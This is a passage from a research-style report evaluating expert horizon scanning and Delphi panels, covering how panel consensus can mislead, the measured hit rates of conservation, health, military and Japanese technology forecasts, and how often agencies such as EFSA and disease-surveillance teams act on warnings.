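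The reviewers asked Kemp and colleagues to map the 20 issues from 2017 onto the full list of 83 from 2020, which would have shown whether experts had proposed the old issues again and the panel had rejected them, or whether nobody had proposed them again. Kemp and colleagues responded by publishing the standardised scores of the 2017 issues and keeping a table of the earlier list. But the 2020 procedure didn't have the new panel rescore the old issues, so those scores don't show which of the two happened.

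Organisers could run a cleaner test by recruiting two panels at the same time from the same pool and having both score one combined list. They could also include a few issues from the previous scan and tell members to ignore novelty when scoring them. The difference between the two panels' scores would show the noise, and the change in the old issues' scores would better show how opinion had moved.

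### Why agreement can rise without accuracy

Delphi rounds tend to bring answers closer together, but this can happen without anyone learning anything. Suppose the true figure is 100 and five experts estimate 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. The organisers report the median, 40, and everyone moves halfway towards it. The new estimates are 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50. The range has halved, but the median is still 40, so the panel's answer is no more accurate. If the experts at the two extremes then drop out, the range halves again, leaving three estimates that are close together but far below the true figure.

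Panel members may move towards the median because they think the others know something they don't, or to avoid standing out or having to justify an unusual answer. Even when answers are anonymous, members see what the majority thinks. *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, which compares Delphi with prediction markets (in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs), lists conformity under group pressure among Delphi's possible drawbacks.

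Panels can lose many members even in a short exercise. Khodyakov and colleagues assigned 119 people to panels, of whom 91 gave first ratings and 79 gave final ones. One of the small panels shrank from 15 active members to 10. Organisers can check whether those who left had answered differently from those who stayed, and can measure the change between rounds using only people who took part in both.

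Kemp and colleagues attributed the large changes between the two rounds of the 2020 bioengineering scan to discussion. Their reviewers had pointed out that such changes can also indicate controversy, and the rankings alone can't show which explanation is right.

### When Delphi rounds do improve accuracy

Experiments that use questions with known answers are more encouraging. Rowe and Wright, in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed studies that compared Delphi with other ways of combining opinions:

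| Delphi compared with | Delphi more accurate | Delphi less accurate | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical groups | 12 studies | 2 studies | 2 studies |
| Ordinary interacting groups | 5 studies | 1 study | 2 studies |

In a statistical group, people answer separately and the researchers combine their answers. The first round of a Delphi panel works in much the same way, so the 12 favourable studies suggest that later rounds often improve the result. The comparison with interacting groups supports the original case against committees, but it rests on only eight studies.

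One explanation is the theory of errors, which Rowe and Wright (1996) supported with an experiment. It holds that people who know more about a question keep their answers, while those who know less change theirs. Suppose the true figure is again 100. Two well-informed experts estimate 95 and 105, and three others estimate 40, 50 and 60. The median is 60. If the well-informed pair keep their estimates and the others move halfway towards the median, to 50, 55 and 60, the panel's average rises from 70 to 73.

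The process works only if the people who refuse to move are usually the better informed. If they are merely stubborn, the average can shift away from the truth. RAND's experiments with students gave some grounds for optimism, because how much people revised their answers depended on how far they were from the true answer as well as from the group's median. Sharing reasons should also help, since members can then judge whether the majority has evidence for its view.

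The benefit may not be specific to Delphi. In their review, Rowe and Wright found that Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured methods. Two studies favoured the nominal group technique, in which people write down ideas privately, discuss them in person and then vote, while one favoured Delphi and three found no notable difference, according to *The Delphi Technique as Forecasting* (2014), a blog summary of the review. In *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* (1989), established work groups made real sales forecasts using four techniques, including Delphi, and all four were more accurate than averaging the members' initial estimates.

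A count of studies doesn't show how large the improvements were. Rowe and Wright caution that the typical laboratory version of Delphi differs in important ways from the original idea. Panels of specialists who exchange detailed arguments could do better than students who see only a median, but they could also do worse on questions about new technology, where it is unclear which members are better informed.

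### Words that mean different things

Measures of agreement can also mislead when panels use words such as "likely" or "possible", because people attach very different numbers to them. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 he and his colleagues had called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies a "serious possibility". Kent had meant a chance of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

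In an experiment published in 2009, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por showed volunteers sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%. Many volunteers gave it a much lower number, and they tended to interpret terms at both ends of the scale as closer to 50% than the definitions allowed. Printing numerical ranges beside the words brought people's interpretations closer to the official meanings.

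Experts can mean different probabilities by the same word on a rating scale, which can create false agreement. If two experts both tick "likely", but one means 55% and the other 85%, the organisers record a perfect match. The scale can also create false disagreement, when two experts who both believe 60% choose different words. Another round of voting may lead experts to choose the same word without bringing their beliefs any closer.

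The same problem affects likelihood-impact matrices, where a word often determines the band and therefore the score. Organisers can reduce it by printing a numerical range beside each word, such as "likely (60–80%)", or by asking for a percentage directly. Experts may still disagree about the percentage, but organisers can see by how much.

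## How often do the developments that panels foresee come about?

Few organisers check how their old issues turned out, but the annual conservation panel has done so. *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) reviews the 15 issues from the panel's first scan, in 2009.

### The first conservation scan after ten years

For each issue, the reviewers wrote a short review of the evidence, counted the scientific papers and news articles that mentioned it before and after 2009, and used a Delphi-style procedure to score how much its importance had changed. They also surveyed conservation organisations, but the survey was more about how the warnings were used than how accurate they were.

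| Outcome after ten years | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread attention and effects | 5 | 33% |
| Moderate effects | 6 | 40% |
| Low effects | 1 | 7% |
| Had not emerged | 3 | 20% |

The top group included microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones and similar devices to collect environmental data. The hit rate is 33% if only this group counts and 73% if the moderate group counts too. Sutherland and Ockendon wrote in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, a blog post about the scans, that almost all the issues had grown in importance, with exceptions such as changes in denitrifying bacteria. "Almost all" overstates this, since four of the 15 issues had little or no effect.

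Fifteen issues are also too few to give a precise rate. The 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 62% for 5 out of 15, and about 45% to 92% for 11 out of 15. Both intervals assume that the issues developed independently of one another. If several depended on the same trend, the uncertainty would be greater.

Another weakness is that most of the reviewers were judging their own work. Eight of the nine had co-written the original scan, Sutherland, Clout and colleagues' *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*. They had reason to want the issues to have grown. They had also probably followed issues such as microplastics more closely than other people had, and so may have overestimated how much attention everyone else had paid to them.

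The article counts are a partial safeguard because an outsider can repeat them. But scientists publish more papers every year, so the count can rise for almost any topic. A topic's share of all papers is a fairer measure. Counts also measure attention, which can come long before a topic has any effect. Synthetic meat was in the top group in 2019, a year before Singapore became the first country to approve the sale of meat grown from cells. Some of the attention may also have come from the scan itself, which other publications have cited 377 times.

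### The look back at the 2016 issues

The conservation panel now looks back each year at the scan from ten years earlier. In the scan for 2026, Sutherland and colleagues discuss six issues from the 2016 list:

| Issue in the 2016 scan | What happened | Problem in counting it as a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial superintelligence | AI took over many conservation tasks, such as identifying species | The examples are of AI in general |
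| China's "ecological civilisation" policies | By 2018, 15 provinces had marked out 0.61 million km² for protection | This measures policy, not its effect on wildlife |
| Unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean | An international agreement in 2021 banned it for at least 16 years | The threat prompted action and did not materialise |
| Sound recorders to detect illegal logging and hunting | The technology developed quite rapidly | Few |
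| Rising testosterone levels in water | More people took testosterone | The evidence is about use, not concentrations in water |
| Satellite tracking of ships | Coverage grew, and AI improved the analysis | Many regions still record industrial fishing poorly |

The Arctic case is the hardest to classify, because the panel was wrong if it was predicting unregulated fishing but right, and early, if it was warning of a danger that governments needed to deal with. Sutherland and colleagues say nobody can determine whether a scan affected what happened to the issues it listed.

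They did not score the six issues or explain why they chose them. The original list, published in *A Horizon Scan of Global Conservation Issues for 2016* by Ockendon, Broad and colleagues, had 15 issues. Even if all six were hits, the hit rate for the whole list could be anything from 40% to 100%, depending on the other nine. If the panel picked the issues with the most to report, the true figure is probably nearer the lower end.

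### Health technologies

Health agencies scan for new treatments, devices and tests so that hospitals can prepare for the useful ones and avoid adopting poor ones too quickly. The agencies assess many technologies and expect some to matter little, so researchers can count both hits and false alarms.

Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, evaluated the predictions of Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre as if they were medical test results. They compared each technology's predicted impact with experts' view of its impact three to five years later.

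| Measure | Meaning | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of high-impact technologies that the centre had flagged | 71% | 36–92% |
| Specificity | Share of the other technologies that it had not flagged | 73% | 64–80% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged technologies that had a high impact | 14% | 6–30% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged technologies that did not | 98% | 92–99% |

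These percentages and intervals fit roughly the following numbers of technologies:

| | High impact | No high impact |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 5 | about 30 |
| **Not flagged** | 2 | about 80 |

Six out of seven warnings were therefore false alarms. But only about 6% of all the technologies had a high impact, so a flagged technology was more than twice as likely as the average one to do so, and about six times as likely as an unflagged one. The centre clearly had some ability to identify high-impact technologies. A false alarm may also do little harm if it only leads someone to take a closer look.

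The 98% figure is less impressive than it seems, because a centre that never flagged anything would have been right about 94% of the technologies. The sensitivity figure appears to rest on only seven high-impact technologies, which would explain its wide interval.

Simpson and colleagues caution that expert opinion is an imperfect measure of impact, and that a warning system exists partly to control how fast hospitals adopt new technologies. If the centre warned about a poor device and hospitals then declined to buy it, the warning would count as a false alarm. The figures also cover only technologies for which the centre had made a prediction, so a technology it had never heard of does not count as a miss.

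Later checks of health scanning have used looser tests. Spain's programme identified 338 non-drug technologies from 2016 to 2023. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary analysis of those from the three main sources, about two-thirds of the total. Of these, 31% had later received a full health technology assessment, a detailed study of whether a health service should adopt something. Scanners had identified each of them three years before its assessment. That is useful notice, but an assessment shows that officials took an interest in a technology, not that it changed healthcare. The scan may even have prompted the assessment. On the other hand, scanners had found some technologies too recently for an assessment to be likely by 2023.

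Scanners in Singapore identified 1,703 technologies from 2020 to 2023 and had fully evaluated 20 of them. Ng, Ju and colleagues (2025) report in *PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons* that 14 of the 20 belonged to fields on a Canadian agency's list of top ten trends. This overlap measures agreement between the two agencies, and only weakly, because the fields were as broad as "artificial intelligence for diagnostics".

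### Technology forecasts with dates

Forecasts that name a year can be tested more strictly than lists of issues. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast influenced its accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon (the number of years between the forecast and the predicted event) had a statistically significant influence. Carie Mullins, a co-author, had prepared a study of old forecasts for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense in 2012, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). That study warned against forecasts with no date, measurement or testable event.

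Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, describe the scoring rule that Fye and colleagues used. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the time horizon on either side of the predicted year. For forecasts made in 2000, an event predicted for 2010 had to happen between 2007 and 2013, and one predicted for 2020 had to happen between 2014 and 2026. A forecast failed if the event came too early or too late.

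Under this rule, about 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those 11 or more years ahead did, even though the rule gave the longer-range forecasts more leeway.

Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate overall than qualitative ones. But experts were the most accurate on whether an event would happen at all, while quantitative methods were the most accurate on when. This partly supports using panels for early warning, because an organisation can often prepare for a development without knowing its exact year. Panels are less useful for deciding whether to spend money now or in ten years.

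### Military technology

Kott and Perconti reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They searched for forecasts from the 1990s about warfare in 2020 and took 81 statements from five sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, a US Army project and a novel. These were mostly the views of individual writers, so the results are better evidence about long-range forecasting in general than about panels.

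Ten senior scientists and engineers working for the US Army assessed the statements, each covering only the fields they knew. A technology counted as available if someone anywhere in the world had demonstrated a complete and tested system, offered it for sale or used it, even experimentally. It did not need to be widely adopted by armies. Assessors could give partial credit on a scale from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". Where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

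The average score was 0.76, but the success rate depends on the definition of success:

| Definition of success | Statements | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| More than half true | 59 of 81 | 73% |
| At least half true | 66 of 81 | 81% |
| Pointed to a direction of research that is still active and has advanced significantly | 72 of 81 | 89% |

The last definition is very lenient. Research on a technology can stay active for decades because nobody has got it to work.

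Kott and Perconti's choices before scoring also affect the result. They removed vague statements and turned conditional forecasts into unconditional ones. A statement that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well would become a forecast that it would be available by then. This penalises cautious writers when the technology fails to appear and gives them too much credit when it does. Some statements also contradict each other. One is that aircraft will carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, and another is that no ground or air platform will have laser weapons. Pooling both guarantees that at least one forecast is wrong.

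Many of the other statements predicted modest improvements, such as a precision-guided mortar round or a drone carrying a laser designator. A high score on these may show that existing research programmes tend to continue. Kott and Perconti left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so their result offers little guidance on the rare catastrophic risks that worry many governments.

The type of technology made a large difference. Statements about sensing, computing, communications and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) found a similar pattern in a 1967 list of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" by 2000. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers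 and communication were correct. Albright suggested that this was because forecasters in 1967 could already see computers getting steadily better and cheaper. A panel's accuracy in a field with a long, steady trend may therefore not carry over to a field without one.

One older study tested a Delphi panel's predictions over 30 years. In 1981 its organisers produced 18 scenarios for mental health care, nine that the panel expected to happen and nine that it did not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had turned out right. Kott and Perconti cite this as broadly similar to their own result. But tossing a coin would get nine right on average, and 13 or more about one time in 20. The study at least allows a comparison with chance, because it includes predictions that something would not happen.

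### Japan's national surveys

The largest record comes from Japan, which has surveyed experts about the next 30 years of science and technology roughly every five years since 1971. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) covers the first five surveys, which had 4,320 topics in total. In each survey, 1,300 to 2,500 respondents estimated when each topic would come about, using a two-round Delphi process. Expert panels later judged whether each topic had been realised fully, partially or not at all.

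About 70% of the topics had come about at least partly. This is the figure that people usually quote, but much of it consists of partial successes. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) compares the five surveys at about the same age:

| Survey | Year of check | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
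| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of fully realised topics fell with each survey. The topics also changed, so the fall does not necessarily mean the experts got worse. Later surveys included more topics about scientific understanding or the widespread use of a technology, and fewer about its development. Widespread use depends on society as well as engineering and is hard to judge, so assessors often settled for "partly realised".

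The rate also depends on which topics are assessed. For the first check, assessors examined 530 of the 644 topics from 1971 and judged 64% of them at least partly realised. According to NISTEP, the government institute that now runs the surveys, they included topics due before 1991, but included later ones only if these had already come about. Counting all 644 topics would lower the rate to about 53%, although the excluded topics were not yet due.

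The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), the latest check, again gives a realisation rate of about 70%. It covered 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. The selection of topics biases the rate downwards, because the 147 from the fifth survey were ones that assessors had previously judged unrealised. The researchers first looked for evidence such as press releases and news articles, then sent the unsettled topics to a network of experts, and finally reviewed the results with specialists. This is a better procedure than asking a panel for its impressions, though a press release may overstate what a company has achieved.

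The assessors of the first five surveys did not compare the predicted year with the actual one, because the actual year was often hard to determine. A topic could therefore come about decades late and still count. The experts had expected, for example, an HIV vaccine by 2003, treatments to prevent the spread of cancer by 2007, and room-temperature superconductors in many industrial products by 2008. Each new survey gave a later date for the cancer treatments.

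In other cases the experts foresaw a need but not the technology that would meet it. In 1992 they predicted that ISDN, a digital telephone network, would connect almost every country by 2004, but other technologies overtook it. Assessors cited a rival technology as a reason for about 30% of the unrealised topics from the fourth and fifth surveys. Earlier panels had done better by describing the service instead of the equipment. In 1971 they foresaw a worldwide computer network for booking travel and hotels, without foreseeing the web.

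### Why the hit rates are not comparable

The rates above range from 14% to 89%, but each depends on what the researchers chose to count:

| Source | What they checked | Test | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutherland and colleagues | 15 conservation issues after ten years | Widespread attention and effects | 33% |
| Simpson and colleagues | Health technologies flagged as important | High impact after three to five years, in experts' opinion | 14% |
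| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts for 11 or more years ahead | Event within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts for 20–30 years ahead | Technology exists somewhere, with partial credit | 76% |
| Albright | 100 innovations predicted in 1967 | "Good and timely", in a panel's opinion | Under 50% |
| Yokoo | Topics from five Japanese surveys | At least partly realised, whatever the date | About 70% |

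A forecast about cloning livestock shows how much the success rate depends on the test used. Just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, Japanese experts predicted that cloning livestock from body cells would become possible in 2015, about 18 years too late. The forecast is a success under the Japanese rule and under Kott and Perconti's, because the technology existed before the deadline. It is a failure under the rule that Fye and colleagues used, which would have required cloning to arrive between about 2010 and 2020. It was also a failure for anyone who relied on it to decide how soon to write laws on cloning. Yokoo blames the error on the use of the median, which can hide the views of a far-sighted minority.

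The forecasts also differed in difficulty. A panel that predicts that current trends will continue can score more hits than one that looks for surprising developments, as horizon scans are supposed to do. The time horizons barely overlapped either, because Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts for more than 20 years ahead, whereas Kott and Perconti studied only forecasts of about 20 years or more. Their 76% therefore doesn't refute the 14%. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) told a NATO audience that accuracy was "76% or better", but that figure reflects one set of fairly lenient rules for counting a forecast as a success.

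### Missed issues and missing baselines

Nearly every review leaves out the important developments that the panel failed to list. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their study, because failing to foresee an enemy's weapon can be as serious as predicting one that never appears.

The annual conservation scans began because conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental costs of biofuels before governments promoted them. President George W. Bush announced a biofuels programme in 2006, and the European Union adopted similar policies, but the costs became clear only much later. Sutherland and Ockendon recall thinking that they might have foreseen the problem if anyone had been looking. The ten-year review doesn't test whether the scans solved this, because it follows up the 15 issues on the list and does not cover later problems that the scans missed.

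Most reviews also lack a baseline. Suppose a third of a panel's issues grow greatly in ten years. The panel has chosen very well if only 5% of comparable issues do so, but no better than a random draw if a third of them do. Simpson and colleagues' study is valuable mainly because it includes technologies that the centre did not flag, which provides a baseline for the 14%.

### How to measure both

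Organisers of horizon scans already have most of what they need for a comparison group. The panel for the 2026 conservation scan, for example, scored about 73 issues that it did not publish. In ten years, assessors could check these and the 15 published issues in the same way.

For a fair test, the organisers would write down now what would count as growth for each issue, with a deadline and a measure such as area affected, sales or number of countries. In ten years, they would give all the issues to outside assessors in random order, without revealing which ones the panel had published. Some assessors would recognise the famous ones, so the organisers should ask them which they remembered and repeat the analysis without those.

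The assessors should measure how much each issue had changed, not how large it was. Otherwise the panel would look bad for following its instructions to leave out important issues that were already well known.

Comparing published with rejected issues tests how well the panel scores issues, but not how well it finds them, because the same people and their contacts supplied both groups. To test the search, the organisers could pick other issues at random from recent papers and news in the same fields and have someone write them up in the same format. If the issues on the long list grew no more often than the random ones, the months of consultation would have added little.

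To count misses, a group that had not seen the scan would list the most important developments in conservation over the past ten years. The organisers would then look for each one in their records. Suppose the group named 20 developments, of which four were on the published list, six were only on the long list and ten were on neither. The panel would have anticipated 20% of them. It would have considered and rejected another 30%, which points to a problem with scoring, and missed the other 50%, which points to a problem with the search. For the ten it missed, someone should also check whether any public sign existed at the time of the scan, because the panel could not have picked them up without one.

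One scan would be too small to show whether published issues grow more often than rejected ones. If 33% of published issues and 20% of rejected ones grew, researchers would need about seven or eight scans of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They wouldn't have to wait for new scans, because the conservation panel's first eight lists are already about ten years old. If the organisers kept the long lists and scores, outside assessors could start on them now. The assessors would have to write the tests for growth after the event, so they should write them before looking up what happened and without knowing which issues the panel published.

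## How often are such warnings acted on?

Nobody knows how often warnings from horizon scans lead to action, because no study has followed a large set of them from publication to decision. Organisations rarely record which warnings influenced them. When a government adopts a policy that matches a warning, its officials have usually also drawn on research, news coverage and lobbying, and the final documents seldom separate these influences. A successful response can also make the warning look false, because the danger never appears.

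People also mean different things by acting on a warning. An agency may discuss it, commission research on it, pass it to another agency or change a rule. The existing counts come from a few fields, and most cover only responses well short of a rule change.

### Conservation organisations

In 2010, researchers asked 12 global conservation organisations whether they had heard of each of the 15 issues in the first annual conservation scan, and whether they were working on it or expected to. They repeated the survey in 2018. Sutherland and colleagues report that awareness and involvement had grown for most of the issues. Involvement grew most for microplastics and for the use of mobile devices to collect environmental data.

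In the first survey, 77% of respondents had not heard of microplastics as an issue, 54% had not heard of synthetic meat and 31% had not heard of environmental uses of mobile devices. These percentages cannot come from 12 respondents, but they match 10, 7 and 4 out of 13, so one organisation may have sent two replies.

The panel clearly recognised the issue of microplastics before many professionals did. The later rise in organisations' involvement is weaker evidence that anyone acted on the scan, because microplastics were widely covered in the news by 2018 and the organisations would have noticed them anyway.

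Involvement in all 15 issues would not have been ideal either. Three had not emerged after ten years, so an organisation that ignored those three probably lost nothing.

### Food safety

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has a more regular system. Its Emerging Risks Exchange Network, founded in 2010, brings together delegates from European countries to discuss signals and decide whether each one is an emerging risk. EFSA defines an emerging risk as one from a newly identified hazard, or from an unexpected rise in exposure or susceptibility to a known hazard. The network can recommend collecting data, starting a full risk assessment or consulting other bodies. It discussed 63 signals from 2010 to 2014, according to *Risk identification in food safety* (2017).

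Later figures show how many issues the network and a parallel group of stakeholders judged to be emerging risks. Food Safety Magazine's *Emerging food safety risks in Europe* reports the figures for 2021, EFSA (2024) for 2023, EFSA's *Emerging risks and horizon scanning* for 2024, and Georgiev, Chobanov and colleagues' *2025 EFSA Annual Report Emerging Risks and Horizon Scanning Activities* (2026) for 2025.

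| Year | Issues discussed or assessed | Judged emerging risks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| 2023 | 32 | 5 | 16% |
| 2024 | 38 | 7 | 18% |
| 2025 | 25 | 4 | 16% |

EFSA has not counted issues at the same stage every year, so the drop after 2021 may not mean that the experts became stricter. In 2025, they decided that 17 of the 25 issues needed more information and that four were not emerging risks.

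EFSA does not publish a matching count of how many warnings were followed up. In *Emerging risks identification on food and feed*, Donohoe, Garnett and colleagues (2018) reviewed the procedure and found that nobody had defined who was responsible for acting on the issues. EFSA also had no method for estimating how much risk its warnings had helped to avoid. It cannot impose precautions itself because its role is limited to assessing risks.

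The 2025 report does mention some individual follow-ups. One of the four emerging risks was the illicit use of Cafodos, a mixture that hides signs of spoilage in fish. EFSA told the EU Food Fraud Network about it and suggested targeted inspections. The entries for the other three risks contain recommendations but no such referral. EFSA also warned the EU's disease control agency about Oropouche virus, which mosquitoes can spread.

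In 2024, EFSA listed trifluoroacetic acid, a breakdown product of the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS, as an emerging risk. By 2026, EFSA was reviewing how much of the substance people can safely consume. The European Commission had requested the review, but Georgiev and colleagues do not say whether the earlier warning prompted the request.

EFSA runs a separate scan for broader and longer-term developments, and records an outcome for each signal. In 2025 it closed 11 of 14 signals because actions were "in place" or "implemented", kept two open and decided that one needed no action. By this count EFSA acted on 79% of the signals, but it uses the word "action" loosely:

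| Signal | What EFSA counted as action |
|---|---|
| Terrorist and cyber attacks on the food supply | It chose an attack as the scenario for its 2026 crisis exercises |
| Carbon offsetting schemes that plant invasive species | It raised the issue at a workshop on plant health |
| Phosphorus from sewage in animal feed | The law already banned it, and EFSA would assess it if the law changed |
| Employees' fear that AI will make them obsolete | Staff had received training about AI, and none had reported anxiety |

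Only the crisis exercise is clearly a new precaution against the danger described in the signal. The labels given to signals also vary between reports. *Horizon Scanning Report 2nd Semester of 2025* (Bottex and Maggiore, 2025) lists contaminants from warfare among the signals "already dealt with", while the annual report says they needed no further action.

EFSA can close a signal before anyone has solved the problem, as it did with AI-designed proteins. In December 2025 the signal was still open because EFSA had no method for judging the risk of a protein that did not match anything in existing databases. EFSA's *Horizon Scanning Report 1st Semester of 2026* (2026) moved it to "actions already implemented". EFSA had asked national authorities about the topic, learned that they were doing no work on it, and then included it in a contract to map experts and organisations later in the year.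 That is a sensible first step, but someone would still have to develop a new method for assessing the proteins.

### Disease surveillance

Disease surveillance comes closer to a true action rate, because a particular team often has the job of responding. *Evaluation of a multi-component early warning system for pastoralist populations* covers two years of alerts among herding communities in Doolo zone, Ethiopia, where the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) responded to some of them:

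| Stage, February 2019 to January 2021 | Number | Share of all signals |
|---|---|---|
| Signals received | 1,010 | 100% |
| Passed a first check | 265 | 26% |
| Verified as events | 168 | 17% |
| Assessed for risk | 119 | 12% |
| Became alerts | 58 | 6% |
| MSF responded | 29 | 3% |

MSF therefore responded to 3% of signals and 50% of alerts. The 50% figure is the better measure of how often it acted on warnings, because most signals had failed a check. However, 49 verified events never received a risk assessment, and some may have deserved a response. Other organisations may also have responded to alerts that MSF did not.

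From June to October 2023, South Korea's disease control agency collected 99,945 items from the internet, of which 2,844 met its criteria and 425 described events that might threaten the country. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* reports that the agency shared information about 35 of these events internally and published information about 96, including 37 in its online travel health advice. These figures show how often the agency passed information on, but it is unknown how many travellers or doctors acted differently as a result.

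International reporting has gaps too. In a statement to the 2026 World Health Assembly, Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, asked for more information about verification requests that had gone unaddressed for 24 hours and the reasons for the delays.

These systems mostly deal with events already under way, for which there is often a standard response such as a vaccination campaign. When a panel warns about a technology ten years ahead, there is rarely a standard response or a team responsible for acting, so people probably act on a smaller share of such warnings.

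### The gap between warning and response

When leaders fail to act on warnings of conflict, the usual explanation is that good warnings arrived in time but the leaders lacked political will. People often say this about the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. *Warning without response*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, also cites limited political will, but adds that early warning systems often start too late, when a crisis is already imminent.

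*When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (King's College London, 2019) recounts that Christoph Meyer, a professor at the college, wondered whether warnings about violent conflict had really been so plentiful, good and timely. *Warning about war*, by Meyer, De Franco and Otto, examines this question using warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. The warnings went to the United States, Britain, Germany and three international organisations. Some came from diplomats and analysts inside the system, and others from journalists and charity workers outside it.

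In the book's first chapter, *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) describe a conflict warning as an attempt to persuade policymakers to pay attention, change their minds and then mobilise to prevent or limit violence. The attempt can fail at any of these steps. An official who believes a warning may still have no workable way to respond, and a better forecast would not solve that problem.

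The characteristics of the conflict, the political context, and the relationship between the source and the recipient all affect whether a warning persuades people. The relationship includes whether officials know and trust the person warning them, so a warning from an unfamiliar expert may get less attention than an equally accurate one from a colleague.

Meyer and Otto (2016) argue in *How to warn* that researchers should distinguish signs of a coming conflict from actual warnings. For example, news that a militia is buying weapons is a sign, and it becomes a warning when someone tells a decision-maker what may follow. Critics who later count every sign as a warning will exaggerate how often warnings were ignored. Many entries in horizon scans are closer to signs, because they describe a development without telling any particular official what to do about it.

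The four cases in the book all ended in serious violence. They can help explain why warnings failed, but they cannot show how often warnings fail, because they leave out wars that a timely response prevented and warnings of wars that would never have happened.

### The Day Review

The Cabinet Office's *Review of Cross-Government Horizon Scanning* (2012) examined why the British government made so little use of horizon scanning. Jon Day, chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, led the review. He and his team consulted senior officials, policymakers and scanners through workshops, questionnaires and meetings. The government received the review at the end of 2012 and declassified it in January 2013.

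About 20 departments and agencies were scanning regularly, and the review concluded that Britain did not lack the resources. But scanners often chose their own topics, or worked for people who had only a vague idea of how they would use the results, so they produced generic reports that did not help much when someone later had a specific question. The reports were often long and badly presented, and they rarely included policy implications.

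Ministers and senior officials had little time for issues that might not matter for 50 years, if ever. Nobody had a full view of the work across government, so departments duplicated one another's efforts and reports failed to reach the right people. Scans that a department commissioned for its own objectives often had more influence than those covering several departments.

A drawback of commissioning scans is that the officials who choose the topic may never ask about dangers they have not thought of. The review acknowledged this and recommended keeping scans independent while involving likely users early and working out the policy implications with them.

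It recommended that the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, become the champion of horizon scanning. A group of departmental heads would meet every term to discuss the findings and decide what to do, supported by a secretariat of three or four people. *New structure to help plan for long term* (Chambers, 2013) reported that the government accepted the recommendations in full. The government later merged two central scanning teams and promised to publish more of its work, according to the UK Government's *Horizon scanning the government's response to the Science and Technology Committee's report* (2014).

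Earlier reforms had not lasted. Ross (2013) pointed out in *Civil servants have built a telescope* that the Cabinet Office had scrapped a security-focused scanning team in 2010 and rebuilt the capacity three years later. This is a serious problem for long-range warnings, because a team may be disbanded before the developments it warned about arrive.

The Government Office for Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* (2025) still uses the review's definition of horizon scanning and calls the review's recommendations influential. It is unclear how fully departments carried them out, or whether ministers then acted on more warnings. The review was based on people's opinions and did not trace what had happened to individual scans, so its list of causes is plausible but cannot show which did the most damage.

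### Three cases in which action followed

The best example of a scan leading directly to a new rule comes from Australia. The International Biosecurity Intelligence System searches news, research and social media for signs of animal and plant disease, and registered users sort the results. It picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. Further searches showed that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad. In response, the Australian government required all used aquaculture equipment to be decontaminated on arrival.

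The scan appears to have caused this action, because it identified the specific route that the new rule was meant to block. The circumstances were unusually favourable. The virus was already known, the government had been using the system since 2006, and border officials could apply a simple precaution. It is harder to tell whether the rule prevented an outbreak, because nobody knows whether infected equipment would otherwise have reached Australia.

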